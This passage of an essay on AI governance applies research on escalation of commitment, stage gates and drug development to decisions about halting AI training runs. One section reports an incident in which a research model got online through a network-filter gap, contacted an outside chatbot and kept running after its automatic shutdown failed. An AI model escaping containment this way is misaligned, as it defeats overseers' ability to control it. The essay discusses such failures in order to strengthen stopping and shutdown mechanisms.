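The usual explanation is that people defend their own decisions. Participants who had made the launch decision did persist more often, but once the researchers allowed for what each person believed about the product, the difference was no longer statistically significant. (With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.) The main cause was a failure to update beliefs. The researchers modelled a person's new belief about something like market share, F₂, as

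F₂ = α₁N + α₂F₁ + α₃S₁

where N is the new information, F₁ is the person's earlier belief about the same thing, and S₁ is the earlier opinion of the whole product. A person who updates correctly has an α₃ of zero, because liking a product is no evidence about its market share. The estimates of α₃ were positive for both market share and market growth. Participants also gave less weight to factors on which the news had disappointed them, although they had learned nothing new about how much each factor mattered.

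A developer could make both mistakes at a gate. Suppose its managers start with a 5% estimate that a model is dangerous, and a test then gives a result that is nine times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Their estimate should rise to 32%, which is above the break-even limit of 23% at the second gate in the example. If their good opinion of the model leads them to treat the result as only three times as likely from a dangerous model, their estimate rises to 14% and they continue. Or they may decide, after a bad score in hacking, that the hacking test was never very informative. The developer can guard against both mistakes by writing down before the test how much each possible result should change the estimate and which result would stop the run.

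Novelty may also make projects harder to stop, and few projects are as novel as training the most capable model yet built. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone proposed that managers are especially reluctant to end innovative projects. Biyalogorsky and colleagues read their results as showing that such projects often keep their funding while they fail. Further work by Schmidt and Calantone in 2002 was consistent with this.

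### Choosing who decides

If favourable beliefs keep people from stopping a project, replacing the decision maker helps only if the new one has different beliefs. In the valve experiment, participants who had no part in the launch but had formed a good opinion of the product behaved much like those who had launched it. A safety officer who has sat through a year of optimistic planning meetings may therefore be no more willing to stop a run than the person who started it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend giving the decision to somebody with no prior beliefs about the project. They also cite research on commercial lending in which changing the decision maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

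A later result complicates this advice. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) presented the initial project as a real option. People who had seen the project this way treated later bad news as worse and more important. They escalated less, so in this setting it was better to keep the same decision maker.

The two findings are compatible if the option format makes people think from the start about what could go wrong. A developer can use both by having the person who starts the run write down the events that should end it, and also giving the power to stop it to a second person who had no part in planning it. If the first person would stop a bad run 50% of the time and the second 70%, and they judged independently, at least one would stop it 85% of the time. The true figure would be lower because they would see much of the same evidence. Two people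 with a veto would also stop more safe runs.

OpenAI and Anthropic both give their chief executives a central role in these decisions. On this evidence, a chief executive is close to the worst person to decide alone, having usually backed the run, announced its purpose and raised money for it. But the evidence about whole organisations is thin. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch*, a study of 211 businesses, reports a lack of hard evidence about which governance structure works best, or whether the choice of structure makes any difference.

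### Weak drug candidates

Drug development provides evidence from real decisions involving a lot of money. A company first gives a new drug to a few people, mainly to check its safety (phase I). It then looks for signs that the drug works (phase II) and runs large trials to confirm them (phase III).

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Firms that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from phase I to phase II. Their phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their candidates went on to phase III or won approval. The pattern was stronger among inexperienced firms with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to give it up, even when that would benefit shareholders.

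The inexperienced firms may also have started with weaker drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which analyses more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that firms choose which compounds to test for commercial as well as technical reasons, so a difference in later success could come partly from that choice. Cash-rich firms might also be able to afford long shots, in which case pursuing them would be sensible rather than stubborn.

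Still, the explanation fits Klingebiel and Rammer's (2021) finding, in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, that firms that drop projects during development run more projects, and more varied ones, than firms that don't. The firms that drop projects also tend to have managers responsible for the whole portfolio and to reward efficient abandonment. An AI developer with one flagship run resembles the firm with one drug. If it has other useful work ready for the same chips and researchers, as Shevlane and colleagues advise, stopping the run wastes less and threatens fewer careers.

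Outside commitments make stopping harder. Guedj's doctoral thesis, *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, examined 4,057 drug candidates at 40 large companies, including 447 being developed under contract with a smaller firm. The companies continued the contracted projects more often than the others, although the contracted projects were less likely to succeed. Guedj suggests that the contracts were too rigid to adapt when circumstances changed. A developer that has promised a customer or a cloud provider a particular model by a particular date is in a similar position, so its contract should allow for a hold.

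The developer should also set aside a budget for delay. If a run has ten tests, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a budget for two holds would cover the false alarms in a safe run about 99% of the time. At the earlier cost of 30 per hold, the developer would reserve 60. The drug evidence suggests that spare money also lets managers prolong a weak project, so the developer should reserve this money for holds and the tests carried out during them, and not let the team spend it on more training.

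### Gates that let everything through

A company can hold every scheduled gate meeting and still never stop a project. In *The Stage-Gate® Idea-to-Launch Process*, Cooper, who created the stage-gate process, lists governance among the main difficulties and calls for "gates with teeth".

*Stage-Gate Escalation* describes how projects at the former mobile phone maker Sony Ericsson got through gates meant to limit early commitment. At first, so much was uncertain that nobody could show a business case was wrong. Later, once better information was available, teams concentrated on finishing the product and had little encouragement to update the case. If they did revise it downwards, the attention this drew from the rest of the organisation seemed to make cancellation less likely. Data from a second company showed the same three patterns.

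At Sony Ericsson, the project benefited when information was missing. An AI developer can reverse this with an automatic hold, which stops training if a test result, revised forecast or sign-off is missing at the gate and lasts until it arrives. Otherwise a team under pressure gains by running its tests late. The hold should take effect without a meeting, because the people attending would be those most eager to continue.

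The finding about attention is more troubling for AI. An alarming result may bring senior engineers to the project, and they will look for a way to rescue it. That is welcome if they remove the cause of the danger, but they may only improve the test score. Somebody else should therefore choose the test the repaired model has to pass.

Outsiders can check whether a gate has any effect by counting how often it stops something. In the three-stage example, the test flags 22% of models. If each model had a 22% chance of being flagged, the chance of 12 in a row passing would be only about 5%. A developer whose models passed 12 times in a row might have trained unusually safe models, or its test might be too weak. To tell which, outsiders would need a dated record of the criteria and results, held outside the company so that nobody could revise it afterwards.

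The best-known case for stricter criteria comes from AstraZeneca. After a poor run of results, the drug company began requiring stronger evidence on five points: the biological target, the drug's action in the relevant tissue, its safety, the choice of patients and its commercial potential. Its scientists reported in 2018 that the share of candidates getting all the way through phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The improvement is large, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison of one company, which also made other changes. The success rate also does not count any good drugs that the new criteria rejected.

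Strict gates can also do harm. *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008) argues that rigorous review criteria can restrict what a team learns and so hurt the performance of novel products. A team that must meet fixed targets has little reason to follow up an unexpected result. Cooper now stresses learning over control. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (Cooper and Zhao, 2026) argues that many companies use decision systems designed for a slower world, and that the challenge today is to learn as fast as possible.

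For a training run, lower sales of a novel product would be acceptable if that avoided a disaster. The loss of learning matters more, because testers who check only a fixed list will miss dangers that nobody listed. A developer can avoid much of that loss by setting strict consequences for a bad result while letting testers investigate anything that looks odd. Cooper and Zhao's advice suits products that a company can withdraw. Learning quickly is a poor aim if the fastest way to learn is to give an untested model more tools.

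### Goals that change to keep a project alive

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, raise a deeper objection to treating projects as options. The holder of a financial option waits, unable to change the value of the underlying shares, and on a fixed date either uses the option or lets it expire. A company developing a technology constantly changes what it has, and usually faces no expiry date.

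This leads to what Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure". If a team misses a technical target, it has shown only that it could not reach the target with that much time and money. If some customers reject the product, others might still want it. A team can therefore always propose another attempt or a new purpose, including one that nobody had thought of when the project began. Managers at one technology company told Adner and Levinthal about a set of projects known as "death row", which the company had agreed to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

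Executives with many projects can also give one up more easily than the managers running it, whose careers depend on it. The more freedom these managers have to redefine the goal, the less likely the company is to abandon the project, and a valuation that assumed timely abandonment can then be badly misleading. Adner and Levinthal propose fixing the permitted goals and deadlines at the start, though they accept that a company that keeps to them will sometimes throw away a promising discovery.

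McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that a company can change a project's scale or direction as well as abandon it, and that criteria fixed at the start reflect only what the company knew then. They compare a project to a ship exploring an uncharted river for gold. The captain cannot plan each turn before leaving, and may find that the gold is best reached by land. They blame well-known failures such as the Iridium satellite network on companies that committed at once instead of in stages. They also list other ways to make stopping easier, including regular evaluation, visible costs, outside pressure and making failure less threatening to those involved.

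Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, argues that escalation of this kind is likely mainly outside unregulated, profit-making companies. The experiments with executives and the drug evidence give some reason to doubt that the pursuit of profit prevents it so reliably. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal object that their critics treat a strategic choice as a mere problem of implementation. A company can't have the full benefit of both open-ended exploration and reliable abandonment.

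AI developers face the same choice. A team whose model fails a gate can propose keeping it as a research prototype, restricting it to staff, or giving it one more round of RL to correct the fault. Any of these might be reasonable, but together they could keep a dangerous model in training indefinitely. Even an internal prototype can do harm, as OpenAI's July incident showed.

McGrath and colleagues are right that a developer will learn things during the run that it could not have put in its criteria. But it can let the model's purpose change without changing the safety conditions to match. Under one workable rule, the developer may tighten a condition at any time, but a looser condition applies only to later runs. A run might then stay on hold because of a threshold that turns out to have been too strict, but the threshold is binding only if the developer accepts that risk.

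The objection also supports requiring a safety case. A gate that stops a run only when somebody proves that the model cannot be made safe will never stop one, because more training might always help. A safety case requires the team to show that the next stage is acceptably safe, and the run stops if the team cannot do so on the day of the decision.

### Making sure that a stop works

Stopping a run also depends on a shutdown mechanism that works. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got online through a gap in a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

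That is five times as long as OpenAI's rule allows for clearing an alarm. The monitor worked here, so better detection would not have helped.

The developer should test the shutdown on the real system before the run and again whenever the system changes. It would need 59 successful drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that the shutdown works at least 95% of the time. This is practical if each drill sets training back by only a few minutes, since the run can resume from a checkpoint. Some drills should take place under normal conditions, and others when the person usually responsible is asleep or the automatic system is broken.

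According to TechSpot, OpenAI then decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run with further improvements to alignment. This is evidence that companies will sometimes give up a model after a failure. How much the decision cost OpenAI is unknown, and abandoning a research model is probably easier than abandoning the next flagship product.

### When the dangerous model would sell

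All the research on products and drugs concerns projects that were bad for the company. Keeping the failing valve was a mistake by the company's own standards, and an executive who thought more clearly would have dropped it. But a dangerous AI model may be a commercial success, because the abilities that make it dangerous are often the ones customers will pay for. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful both to the software's owners and to criminals.

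In the three-stage example, a developer that ignored harm to others already had a reason to finish a flagged model, even though a dangerous model earned nothing. Suppose instead that a dangerous model sells for 200, the same as a safe one, and still does 400 of harm to other people. A flagged model has a 64% chance of being dangerous. The developer now gains 140 by finishing it, while society, including the developer, loses about 115 on average.

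New deciders and fixed criteria would not make this developer stop, because they correct mistaken beliefs and the developer is right that it will profit. To change its decision, somebody would have to impose a penalty of more than 140 for finishing a flagged model. If the developer paid only when the model turned out to be dangerous, the penalty would have to exceed 220. The developer would also have to expect to pay it, and no company could pay for a very large disaster.

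An AI developer sometimes has stronger reasons to stop than a product manager does. A failed product rarely leads to a criminal investigation of its maker, whereas an AI developer whose model attacks another company may face one, and may also lose customers, staff and political support. These consequences give even a selfish developer some reason to stop, but they are smaller when the harm is delayed or hard to trace to one company.

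### The resignations of 2026

Two departures in the autumn of 2026 give some evidence of how these incentives look to insiders. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and described the company's culture as "broken". OpenAI replied that it was improving its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

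Robinson's criticism deserves weight because someone in that job sees much of the evidence behind the company's decisions. But it is a judgement about the company's culture, and does not show that OpenAI overrode a particular gate. People who resign in protest are also not representative of employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed even though he puts the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%. He considers current models low-risk.

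OpenAI's pauses in August and September give its reply some support, but they show only that it will accept a short delay after an incident. Neither side's evidence shows whether it would abandon a finished model worth billions because of a test result alone.

The departures could themselves weaken the gates. Suppose ten reviewers assess a model, and seven put the chance of danger at 10% while three put it at 60%. The average is 25%, just above the break-even limit of 23%, so the run stops. If the three who put it at 60% leave, the average falls to 10% and the run continues, although nothing about the model has changed. In October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. That advice makes sense if such people have no real influence over decisions, but following it would do harm if they do.

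A decision-maker outside the company would depend less on who stays there. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments, academics and civil society help set risk thresholds and monitor how close models are to them. The drawbacks would include slower decisions and less knowledge of the model. An outside body would also need the raw test results, because if it saw only the company's summary, it would start with the company's beliefs.
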